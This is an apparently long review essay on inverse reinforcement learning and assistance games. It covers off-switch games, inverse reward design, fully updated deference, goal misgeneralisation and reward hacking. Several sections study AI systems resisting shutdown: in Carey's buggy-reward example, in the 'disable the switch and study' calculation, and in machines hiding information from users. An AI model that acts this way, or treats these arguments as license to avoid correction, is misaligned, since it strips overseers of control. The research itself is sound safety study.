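| Probability that the plan is good | Acting | Waiting, if the commuter is always right | Waiting, if right 90% of the time | Waiting, if right 60% of the time |
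|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 6 |

In this example, waiting is better exactly when the commuter's accuracy is higher than the machine's confidence in its plan. The machine therefore has reason to defer only if it is uncertain enough and the person is competent enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a perfectly rational person, a machine never gains by disabling the switch, and that it gains by waiting whenever it thinks the plan could be either good or bad. A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might err. They don't always consider a lack of deference a defect, since a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

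A fixed error rate is a simplification, and the paper also considers a Boltzmann-rational person, who errs less when more is at stake. A commuter who is right nine times in ten about a stake of 10 is right only about 55 per cent of the time about a stake of 1. A machine that is 60 per cent confident should then ask about the large matter and decide the small one alone. If the machine's belief about the plan's value is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

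Δ = σ² · E[slope] − |μ| · P(override)

The slope is how much more likely the person is to let the plan go ahead when its value rises by one unit. P(override) is the probability that the person decides against the machine's best guess. The first term is what the machine gains because overrides depend on the plan's value, and the second is what it would lose if they came at random.

Making a machine as uncertain as possible is a poor way to get it to defer to people, because a machine with no idea what people want can't pick a plan worth proposing. In the paper's calculations, a machine created the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness fell faster when it had more plans to choose from.

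*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a machine that estimates a person's preferences from what the person communicates. If the person makes mistakes, the machine will leave its off-switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. A learning method that gives a single best estimate with no measure of uncertainty therefore risks producing a machine that disables its off-switch.

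### A written reward as evidence

People can also make mistakes when they give machines goals by writing reward functions. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. It doesn't occur to her that the robot might meet lava, so her reward function has no sensible score for it. A robot that took the function literally might drive into it.

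Their proposal is to treat the written reward function as an observation about the one Alice had in mind. The behavioural model is

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β · average true reward of the resulting behaviour in training)

A designer is likely to write a function that leads to good behaviour in the environments they had in mind. Alice's test maps contained no lava, so her function would have worked equally well there whether she hates lava or loves it. The robot correctly learns a good deal about grass from her function, but it leaves the probabilities of the possible scores for lava unchanged.

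Maximum-entropy IRL gives a simple approximation of this method. The robot works out how it would behave in training under the written function, then runs IRL as if it had seen an expert behave that way β times. β is larger when the robot assumes Alice is a more reliable designer.

The robot still has to choose how to act when it is uncertain about the reward. Suppose the score for lava is equally likely to be any value from −10 to +10. The average is zero, so a robot that maximises expected reward will treat lava like bare ground and cross it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot plan for the worst case among a sample of plausible reward functions. It then avoids lava, but it would also avoid a pot of gold, because the worst plausible score for that is low too. They expect that having the robot ask the designer will be a better use of its uncertainty.

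"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and 5 per cent of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors gave matching readings in training but different readings for lava, which one of them classed as a target. It worked less well when the reward function depended on a classifier that had already labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because some lava then looked like a target.

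Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because a reward has no natural zero. The best results came from comparing each plan with typical behaviour in training, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. A machine with new capabilities might have no safe, familiar behaviour to fall back on. The method also fails if none of the reward functions under consideration is close to the true one. Its model of the designer doesn't account for systematic mistakes.

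A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets designers write a separate reward function for each environment and combines these functions as separate evidence about the reward they intend. This was less work for the designers and gave better results overall. It resembles using several environments to narrow down an inferred reward function, except that the designer supplies the reward functions directly.

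### A machine that has learned enough

In the table above, a machine that is 95 per cent confident has no reason to consult a commuter who is right 90 per cent of the time. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this as an objection to the approach of Russell's group at Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the objection as an attempt to convince the group that its approach won't work. According to LessWrong's page on *updated deference*, a machine that is unsure of its ideal goal may do better to learn that goal by observing people than to obey them. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer.

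Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had acknowledged part of this. In their game, the person's decision about the switch is the only new evidence about what the person wants. If there are other sources of evidence, a machine might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide. Suppose it could study the commuter for a week and then judge whether holding the train is good, with 95 per cent accuracy. Disabling the switch and studying is then worth 0.6 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.05 × (−10) = 5.5, compared with 5 for asking the commuter who is right 90 per cent of the time.

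One reply is that such a machine is right to stop deferring, because by assumption it judges what the commuter wants better than the commuter does, so the commuter gets more of what they want. According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), researchers disagree about whether this behavior is desirable or a flaw.

The reply works only if the machine's confidence is justified. Uncertainty makes a machine correctable only on the questions it treats as open. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is uncertain about the colour and would try to learn more about it, but no answer would make it give up the paperclips.

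Earlier sections suggest that learning people's true utility function isn't easy, although a forum post, *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?*, calls it the easy step because even a misaligned agent would want to know it. By Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, a machine that could predict everything a person does still couldn't tell which parts were mistakes. But this lasting uncertainty wouldn't make the machine defer. If it can already predict whether the commuter will press the switch, it learns nothing by waiting to see.

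### Errors in the machine's own model

The theorems about deference assume that the machine reasons from correct probabilities. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) states a strong version of this assumption, that the person and the machine both know the statistical model that generates the person's tastes and errors. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single bug in the machine's reward function can remove its incentive to follow shutdown commands.

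In his example, a machine chooses between a safe plan worth 1 and a risky plan worth 2 − 52θ. The person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, making the risky plan worth either 2 or −50. In one case in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, so the machine calculates that the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. It then chooses the risky plan whatever θ is and whatever the person advises. There is a 5 per cent chance that the bug is present and θ = 1, in which case the result is −50. This lowers the average result by 2.5. The other cases add at most 1.45, so people would do better not to use the machine.

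Adding a shutdown instruction doesn't help. The faulty machine expects at least 2 from continuing and 0 from stopping, so it ignores the instruction. It is uncertain about θ, but the error is in a part of the model that it treats as certain.

Carey then considers a machine with a hard-coded shutdown. The person orders the safe plan, then a shutdown if the machine has disobeyed. This is worth 1 when the machine works and 0 when it doesn't, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes even a working machine switch itself off. A reward that exactly makes up for what the machine loses by shutting down is fragile, since the machine will avoid the switch if it gains even slightly by doing so.

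Carey's machine doesn't contradict Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorems, because it breaks their assumptions. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism exists for cases in which other assurances have failed, so it shouldn't depend on the whole prior and reward model being right. He would prefer it to depend on one small module that engineers can verify. Smitha Milli and colleagues propose that the machine obey for a trial period and check whether its model predicts the person's orders. That might reveal a reversed sign, but Carey warns that a safeguard against some errors still leaves the machine uncorrectable when it has others. The trial period could also miss the false beliefs and short-sightedness discussed in earlier sections, because they don't necessarily make the model's predictions worse.

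### Helpers that hide information

In the original assistance game, both players see the whole state of the world. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, drop this assumption and ask whether a machine that fully shares a person's goals would ever keep information from them. They define observation interference as taking an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects on the world and the same reward. They prove that interfering is sometimes the best thing for the machine to do.

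One reason a machine might interfere with what a person sees is to communicate. Suppose a machine knows that a train's connection will fail today but can't send messages. It could blank out that train on the departure board. A commuter who knows the machine's habits would take the blank as a warning, but would no longer see the platform number. Emmons and colleagues prove that there is always an equally good pair of policies, one for the machine and one for the person, that avoids interference overall, but it may require the person to follow unnatural conventions. In their experimental model, the incentive to interfere grew with the amount of private information the machine had.

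A machine might also hide information to find out what someone wants. If it conceals the journey times, the commuter's choice shows how much they mind changing trains. This incentive disappears if the commuter can tell the machine how much they mind, or plays the game optimally.

The third reason comes from the Boltzmann model. Suppose one route is always better, by 0.5 on half of mornings and by 7.5 on the rest. With β = 1, a commuter who sees the exact difference each morning picks the worse route on 38 per cent of the mornings when the difference is 0.5, and loses 0.10 a day on average across all mornings. A commuter who knows only that the average difference is 4 rarely picks the worse route, and loses 0.07 a day on average. A machine that assumes this model would therefore hide the exact differences. If real people don't make mistakes in this way, it would be withholding information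 for no benefit.

Emmons and colleagues don't call any of this deception, because a person who knows the machine's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. But few users of an advanced AI would know its policy that well.

Limited information also affects whether a machine lets a person switch it off. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), a rational machine always defers to a person who has more information than it does, and never to one who has less. Even so, giving the person more information or the machine less can make the machine defer less. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together guarantee that a machine in an assistance game will accept shutdown. One is that the machine has all the information the person has observed, and another is that the person never asks for an unnecessary shutdown. Designers can't rely on either condition,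 because an advanced machine would often have information that its users lack, and users sometimes panic.

People may also mislead a machine, since they have a reason to exaggerate their preferences if the machine adds them up. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a setting in which several people first show what they like by choosing between options, and the machine then maximises the total. People have to live with the options they choose, so they are less tempted to mislead the machine by choosing options they like less.

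### An assistant that builds houses

Researchers had previously solved assistance games only in tiny worlds with at most about 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for a game with more than 10^400 possible goals. The game is a version of Minecraft in which a person sees the blueprint of a house and the assistant doesn't. Both can place and break blocks on an 11 by 10 by 10 grid. Each correct step adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1.

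The first attempt used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It failed because an assistant that doesn't know the goal mostly places wrong blocks at first, so the assistant learned to do almost nothing. The best PPO variant built 7 per cent of the house. AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. Given everything that has happened so far, a neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next. A search program then uses these predictions to compare possible sequences of actions.

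Training the assistant also requires a model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight, using recordings of five people. The models that only pursued reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted people badly, and assistants trained with them did worst. The Boltzmann-like model finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42 per cent. The pure imitation model predicted individual actions best but built too slowly, finishing 17 per cent. The team chose a model that combines imitation and planning, which finished 44 per cent.

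With that simulated person, and houses that weren't in the training data, the results were:

| Assistant | Blocks the person placed or broke | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict what people do | 240 | 2% |
| The same, then trained to imitate an expert helper | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

The two baselines correspond to code completion and to the first stage of training a chatbot. The comparison is a little unfair to the second baseline, which had only nine recorded sessions of expert help to imitate. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, partly because a single move, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge on its own.

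Sixteen people then each built a house alone, with the imitating assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper, in varying order. For helpfulness, they rated the imitating assistant 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They were especially impressed that it learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the person broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

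This is good evidence that a machine can help real people by planning under uncertainty about a very large number of goals. It also comes close to the kind of test, with assigned goals, that the models of human error lacked. But the network learned to infer goals from thousands of simulated sessions in which the right answer was available, and nobody has equivalent data that labels people with their true values. A house is also a goal that people can see and agree on. The study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off.

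No direct successor on this scale seems to have appeared by October 2026. Laidlaw and colleagues suggested applying the method to chatbots, with messages as actions and a language model playing the user. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) does something similar for assistants that decide whether to ask a clarifying question or act. A language model plays the user and is told the user's intention. The assistant has a different model of how users behave, so it has to cope with being somewhat wrong about the user it is helping. Because that user is simulated, the setup can't show whether the assistant's model is close enough to real users.

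## Using an inferred reward function in a different kind of AI

Suppose the inference has worked, and researchers have the commuter's true reward function. It penalises every minute of travel, and it penalises distress among the other passengers far more heavily. Engineers then build an AI of a new design and want it to work for the commuter. If the argument for architecture independence is right, they can reuse the reward function as it is. But even a correct reward function isn't enough, because three further conditions have to hold:

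- *Shared concepts.* The machine's own picture of the world has to contain something that matches "passenger" and "distress", and the engineers have to be able to find it.
- *The right goal.* Training has to make the machine pursue the reward, and not something that merely accompanied the reward in training.
- *Resistance to optimisation.* The reward function has to stay accurate for the plans with the highest scores, including plans that no person would think of.

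### Finding the reward's terms in the machine

Most work on IRL gives the person and the machine the same list of states, so it doesn't address whether they share the same concepts. An advanced machine would probably learn its own way of dividing the world into concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why this matters in his 2020 essay *The Pointers Problem*.

People's values mostly concern *latent variables*, which are things a person infers rather than senses directly. The commuter on the platform senses only light and sound, and infers the train, the crowd and the angry man from them. The commuter also wants the other passengers to be content, not just to look content, including passengers the commuter will never see. So the commuter's reward function takes as input the passengers' contentment, which is a variable in the commuter's model of the world.

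A person's values may depend on a variable that the machine's model of the world doesn't contain, and in some cases nothing in the world matches that variable. Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. If the machine adopts this person's model, it also adopts the mistakes in it and will predict badly. But if the machine uses a more accurate model, "the happiness of ghosts" has no meaning in that model.

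Asking people doesn't avoid the difficulty. If people rank pictures of possible worlds for a machine, they will mark down worlds with visible mass graves but miss graves that the pictures don't show. The machine may infer that people want mass killings to be hidden. People could rank the machine's possible actions instead, but they would have to predict the results, and some actions may involve concepts they don't have. Someone who lived before modern science couldn't have ranked plans that involve genetic engineering.

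Wentworth reaches these conclusions for an imaginary person who reasons perfectly, so the problem would exist even without human error. He also sees some reason for hope, because the concept "tree" describes a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and recognizing that pattern helps any system predict the world. It is an open question whether the same is true of "distress" or "fairness". Even if a machine has a matching concept, engineers still have to find it in a network whose parts aren't labeled.

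#### Evidence on mismatched concepts

A mismatch can also make the inference wrong. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) starts from the finding that people plan with a simplified version of their surroundings, called a *construal*. A pedestrian who doesn't know about bike lanes may stand in one, and an observer who assumes the pedestrian does know will wrongly infer that they want to be hit by a bicycle.

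Rane and colleagues limit the damage with a theorem. If T is how the world works and T̃ is how the person thinks it works, the loss from ignoring the difference is at most

γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)² · (largest difference between T and T̃)

where |R|max is the largest reward for a step, and the difference adds up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities for one action. For the commuter who thinks the connection holds half the time, when it holds on four days out of five, the difference is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. With γ = 0.9 and a largest penalty of 50, the limit is 2,700 discounted minutes, on a journey that takes fewer than 50. Rane and colleagues call the limit tight, but for a problem as short as this one it gives no useful guarantee. It shows that the harm can grow quickly as people look further ahead, not that it usually does.

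They also ran simulations in mazes where some walls have gaps. Some of the simulated walkers don't notice the gaps, and in two of three mazes they can't reach the goal they prefer without using one. An IRL program that modeled only rewards inferred, with confidence, that these walkers preferred the other goal. A program that inferred rewards and construals together correctly identified the goal they preferred.

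One hundred people then watched the same walks. In the hard case, 70 per cent worked out what the walker preferred, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the three easy cases. So most people take other people's concepts into account, though far from perfectly. The program's task was easier than the one people face in ordinary life, because its designers had supplied the two possible construals. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that such a hard-coded list would be inadequate outside the maze.

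Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, come closer to the problem of moving values into a machine. They ask what happens when a machine learns a person's values from ratings, but judges similarity differently from people. Take a robot that has received ratings for two actions. In the simplest case they analyse, its prediction for a new action is

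c · (rating 1 + rating 2) / (1 + k)

where c is how similar the new action seems to the rated ones, and k is how similar those two seem to each other. Say a person rates taking a child's sweets at −1 and taking a toy at −2, and k is 0.5. (The numbers are only illustrative.) A robot that sees taking a purse as fairly similar, with c = 0.6, predicts −1.2. A robot with c = 0.1 predicts −0.2 and may take the purse.

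Wynn and colleagues asked people to judge written descriptions of actions on ten aspects of value, such as honesty and fairness. Simulated learners then chose among the actions and received the human judgements as rewards. Learners whose sense of similarity was closer to people's took fewer harmful actions while learning and did better on actions they hadn't tried. This is evidence that shared concepts help, though Wynn and colleagues don't claim they are sufficient.

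### Making the machine pursue the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward function shapes the agent during training, but the finished agent acts without using it. The agent may have learned a different goal that earned the same reward in training. If it keeps its skills in new situations but uses them to pursue the wrong goal, this is called *goal misgeneralisation*.

In the standard example, from 2022, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *Institutional AI* (2026) describes another early example, in which agents collected keys to open chests. Agents trained with too few keys kept collecting every key even when there were twice as many as they could use. They had learned to treat a means as an end, the same mistake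 an IRL algorithm can make about Miriam's vaccination.

This is another case of partial identifiability, this time with the machine as the learner. Many goals fit the same rewards, and training produces only one of them. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls it *goal-environment ambiguity* when two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but not elsewhere.

The best recent evidence comes from *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). Brown and Young trained 108 agents to walk to an object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. Some agents had one goal, and others had two in succession. They then offered each agent every possible pair from 24 objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had seen before.

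They gave each object one score per agent and used the Boltzmann formula to predict choices. In about 90 per cent of held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences between objects, although the training reward never compared them. Shape mattered more than colour. Preferences from the first stage also persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal didn't have.

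Both findings count against architecture independence. Brown and Young used convolutional networks, and the bias towards shape fits earlier research on that type, so a network of another type might learn a different goal from the same reward. They didn't test this. Because early goals persist, an inferred reward function would have different effects on two machines with different training histories. However, Brown and Young could predict much of this behaviour from the training history, using a model with only a few parameters. Engineers might therefore learn to anticipate such failures, though mazes with two objects are much simpler than human values.

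Language models can fail in the same way. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always A. The reward was accurate for every question, but the models learned to choose answers by position instead of correctness. The researchers designed the training to cause this failure, so the result shows that it can happen but not how common it is.

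One remedy is to change what training optimises. Suppose the coin is at the end of the level in 999 levels out of 1,000. An agent that always runs to the end gets 99.9 per cent of the possible reward, so ordinary training barely corrects it. In the remaining level it gets no reward, so its regret (the reward it missed) is as large as it can be. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that maximising average reward can produce the wrong goal when levels like this are rare enough, and that minimising the largest expected regret prevents it. The training process still has to be able to produce these levels, so in the commuter example somebody would have to think of the case in which the machine can hold the train.

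### What strong optimisation does to small errors

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) quotes a 2022 definition of *hackable*. A stand-in for the true reward is hackable if it ranks some policy above one that is truly better. Nearly any inferred reward function will meet this definition, but in practice this matters only if the machine finds a policy that the function wrongly ranks above a better one.

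Suppose, for example, that a chatbot gives good answers 10 per cent of the time, ordinary ones 89.9 per cent and grovelling apologies 0.1 per cent. Good answers are truly worth 1 and everything else 0. The learned reward function is right about the good and ordinary answers but gives apologies a score of 2, so its average error is only 0.002. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its original behaviour. As *CriticHack* (2026) notes, the best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by an exponential of its score, here exp(k × score), where a higher k means stronger optimisation.

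| k | Good answers (and average true reward) | Apologies | Average learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.1% | 0.10 |
| 2 | 44% | 3% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 58% | 32% | 1.22 |
| 6 | 20% | 80% | 1.79 |

The learned reward rises throughout, while the true reward peaks and then falls. Up to k = 4, the chatbot improves in some ways while getting worse in others. CriticHack reports the same pattern in robots that train on a learned judgement of video. Their success rate and their rate of handling the wrong object can both rise, so a developer who tracked only success would miss the problem.

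*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a real case like the apology example. A reward model had accidentally learned to give apologies high scores, and the language model exploited this until training collapsed. People can have such blind spots too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback became more persuasive to their human judges, but not more accurate.

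Accuracy on past data is therefore weak evidence of safety under optimisation. According to CriticHack, Fluri and colleagues showed that a reward model with a low prediction error can still lead to high regret. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that this happens because optimisation moves a policy towards cases where the reward is too high. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that the damage comes mainly from errors among the highest-scoring answers, and that a reward model can guide training well if it ranks those correctly.

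That is a problem for IRL because the highest-scoring plans of a capable machine are ones that people have never carried out, so there are no demonstrations of them. Some reward errors also do harm without causing anything that looks like cheating. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that giving a common bad answer a middling score can stall training near that answer.

The usual defence is to train several reward models and distrust answers that they score differently, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes. Similarly, the robot avoided the lava by planning for the worst of several reward functions. Using several models helps only where their scores differ, and models trained on data from the same people may share a mistake.

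### Three designs compared

The conditions are harder to meet for some machines than for others. A route finder such as the one in Google Maps is a planner with an explicit objective. MuZero is a model-based reinforcement learning agent, which learns to predict its environment and plans with those predictions. A chatbot starts as a pretrained language model.

| | Planner with an explicit objective | Model-based reinforcement learning agent | Pretrained language model |
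|---|---|---|---|
| Shared concepts | Easy, because designers write the list of states | Hard, because the agent's learned model has no labels | Easier, because the concepts come from human text, though they may differ from people's |
| The right goal | Guaranteed, because the program maximises the function it receives | Uncertain if the agent plans with its own learned estimate of reward | Uncertain, because the reward can only reshape habits from earlier training |
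| Resistance to optimisation | Weak: a thorough search finds any error within its list of options | Weak: the agent can also find situations that nobody foresaw | Better while a penalty keeps the model near its original behaviour |

No design does well in every row. The planner comes closest, and IRL's greatest practical success used one. But the planner works only because engineers drew the map first, and nobody has a comparable map of everything people care about. Language models do best on concepts but have no natural place for a reward function. The agent in the middle column is the most similar to the brain-like AI that Byrnes expects, and it has the most trouble with inferred values. Future systems may combine these designs, for instance by using a language model to supply concepts to a planner, but they could also combine the designs' weaknesses.

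### Attempts to build a reusable reward

Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat architecture independence as an engineering goal. They use the term "Alignment Waste" for safety training whose results are stored only in one model's parameters, where nobody can inspect them, correct them or move them to the next model. Their alternative learns a reward function directly from expert data, without training an agent. The function gives high scores to situations like those in the data and low scores to any available examples of what to avoid. A separate adjustable curve turns the scores into rewards.

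They would then improve the function in a cycle. AI programs attack it to find flaws, software groups the flaws, a human expert judges the most informative ones, and further tests check each repair before the expert approves it. The published evidence is one illustration in a three-dimensional toy world, where an audit finds a region with a wrongly high reward and a repair corrects it. The paper appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas and is best read as a proposal.

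A deeper problem than the lack of experiments is that a score for resemblance to expert data measures how typical a situation is, not how good it is. If the commuter has never cycled to work, cycling scores badly even if the commuter would love it. Malomgré and Simoens also suggest adding the reward as potential shaping, which guides learning without changing the best long-term policy, so it can't correct a machine whose main goal is bad. For unsafe systems they propose a hard penalty instead, but a strong optimiser would have a reason to look for gaps in it.

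#### A reward from demonstrations

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) tests a method called PARED on language models. PARED describes each answer with eight features, which cover its length, its mix of topics, and another language model's scores for its helpfulness and harmlessness. A simple classifier uses these features, their squares and their products to learn to tell expert demonstrations from the model's own answers. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that an answer came from the expert. This is Ho and Ermon's adversarial method with a classifier small enough for people to read.

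The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, and 4,000 demonstrations, half written for adults and half for children. Another language model compared the trained models' answers with the original model's. The table leaves out ties.

| Training | Wins against the original model |
|---|---|
| Imitating the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Imitation, then a method that trains on pairs of answers (DPO) | 82.0% |
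| Imitation, then PARED | 85.8% |
| Imitation, then PARED with a fixed reward function | 58.1% |

So demonstrations contain useful information that imitation alone doesn't extract. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone won 64.6 per cent and imitation 57.9 per cent. The lead over DPO is less certain, because the margins of error overlap.

The last row matters most for reusing a reward function. In the other PARED runs, the classifier kept learning from the model's latest answers. When Wiliński and colleagues froze it at the start, the model learned to write longer answers because they scored higher, and the average length rose from 574 to 1,480 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). By the end, the reward function scored the model's answer above the expert's in about 92 per cent of comparisons. Because the features have names, the researchers could trace the failure to the weight on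 length. Without length among the features, a frozen reward function did almost as well as an updated one (83.7 per cent against 84.6).

Engineers could reuse a reward function in a different machine only if it were fixed, but the version that worked best had to adapt to the machine it was training. PARED also improved a model from another family, Gemma, and worked with a second set of prompts, but the researchers fitted a new reward function in each case. The study therefore shows that the method transferred, but not that a reward function can.

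Despite the title, the demonstrations came from AI models, not people. Wiliński and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the single AI judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

#### Recovering a model's training goal

Other researchers apply IRL to the AI itself. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small language models to avoid toxic language, then tried to recover the reward function from the models' output. They paired non-toxic text from a trained model with toxic text from the same model before this training, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher. The recovered functions classified text as toxic or not with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger.

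Both figures slightly exceed the accuracy of the reward model used in training. The recovered function is therefore not an exact copy of that model, and the method may have learned to recognise toxicity in general rather than the models' particular goal. The choice of pairs makes this more likely, since it specified which difference the algorithm should detect. An auditor who didn't know what a model was trained for couldn't choose the pairs that way. The recovered function also takes the language model's internal activity as its input, so it depends on the architecture.

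*IR³* (2026) addresses part of this. It trains a separate network to pick out the tuned model's answer from a set whose other answers all come from the untuned model. The score this network learns to assign is the reward. This reward doesn't depend on the tuned model's internals, but *IR³* acknowledges that several reward functions can still explain the same behaviour.

### Byrnes's five doubts

Byrnes gives five reasons for his doubts about IRL, which extend to assistance games, though he isn't fully confident in them:

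1. *Nobody knows how to find human values in an unlabelled model of the world.* This is the problem of shared concepts, and for the AI he has in mind the objection is strong. It weighs less against language models. His own plan faces a similar difficulty, which he hopes to solve with innate detectors and short-term predictors.
2. *The hard problem of wireheading.* Wireheading means seizing control of the signal that measures success. A machine can avoid the simple form by judging plans with the reward function it has now. The hard form arises when the machine learns its goal from people and can influence what they tell it. Assistance games offer a partial answer, because manipulating a person doesn't change what that person wanted in the first place. But the answer requires a correct model of how people respond to influence, and it gives no guidance when their values really do change.
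3. *Fully updated deference.* As the last section explained, a machine that stops deferring once it has learned all it can is dangerous mainly when its model of people is wrong.
4. *Brain-like AI may be incompatible with IRL, and compatible designs may be much weaker.* Nobody can test this yet. AssistanceZero combined learning, planning and uncertainty about the goal, but in a game whose designers had defined every state. If Byrnes is right, the argument for architecture independence fails for the very architecture that he expects.
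5. *Wanting what one person wants right now may not make superintelligence safe.* Better inference wouldn't answer this objection. The person might want something terrible, or something they would reject after an hour's thought. IRL could in principle aim at more considered values, but behaviour shows those least directly.

The first and fourth doubts concern the machine, so whether they apply depends on which AI design becomes dominant. The fifth applies to every design, and someone who accepts it should see IRL as a tool for making helpful assistants rather than a solution to the larger problem.

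### What research on language models offers instead

Some researchers think that work on today's language models will carry over to different systems. If so, there is less need for a separate programme meant to hold for any architecture. Tests of a system's behaviour, such as whether it deceives its users, need only its inputs and outputs. Once researchers knew which experiments were worth doing, they could repeat many of them on a new kind of AI. Language models will probably also help to build and supervise whatever comes next, so it matters whether they are trustworthy.

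Parts of this work would transfer badly. Methods that monitor a model's written reasoning are useless if the new system doesn't write down its reasoning. A test that detects flattery in language models might predict nothing about a system that generalises differently. The case for transfer is stronger for tests and experimental methods, which are easy to repeat, than for particular findings.

Tools for reading a language model's internal concepts will work on a new system only if different systems learn similar concepts from the same world. An inferred reward function depends on the same hypothesis, as in Wentworth's example of the tree. If the hypothesis is false, both approaches lose much of their value for unfamiliar designs, although tests of outward behaviour would still be useful.

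Language models may also make part of IRL unnecessary. Their training text contains a lot about what people value, much of it about situations that no behavioural record covers. A language model could probably predict that most commuters wouldn't want to delay 300 strangers. On this view, language models already represent human values well enough that nobody needs to infer them from ticket data.

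Knowing what people value doesn't make a system act on it. The models that learned to choose answer A had plenty of text about what makes an answer correct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises a more worrying result, in which training a language model on a narrow topic, such as harmful advice, makes it misbehave on many others. Such training seems to change how the model uses its knowledge of human values, and is unlikely to erase that knowledge.

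Engineers could instead use one language model's knowledge as the reward for another machine. Wiliński and colleagues tried a simple version of this by training a model to maximise the helpfulness and harmlessness scores that a larger model gave it. When applied after imitation training, this lowered Qwen's win rate from 79.0 to 73.8 per cent but raised Gemma's from 50.1 to 75.9 per cent, well above the 61.8 per cent that PARED achieved. The scores came from a larger Gemma model, which may have helped Gemma.
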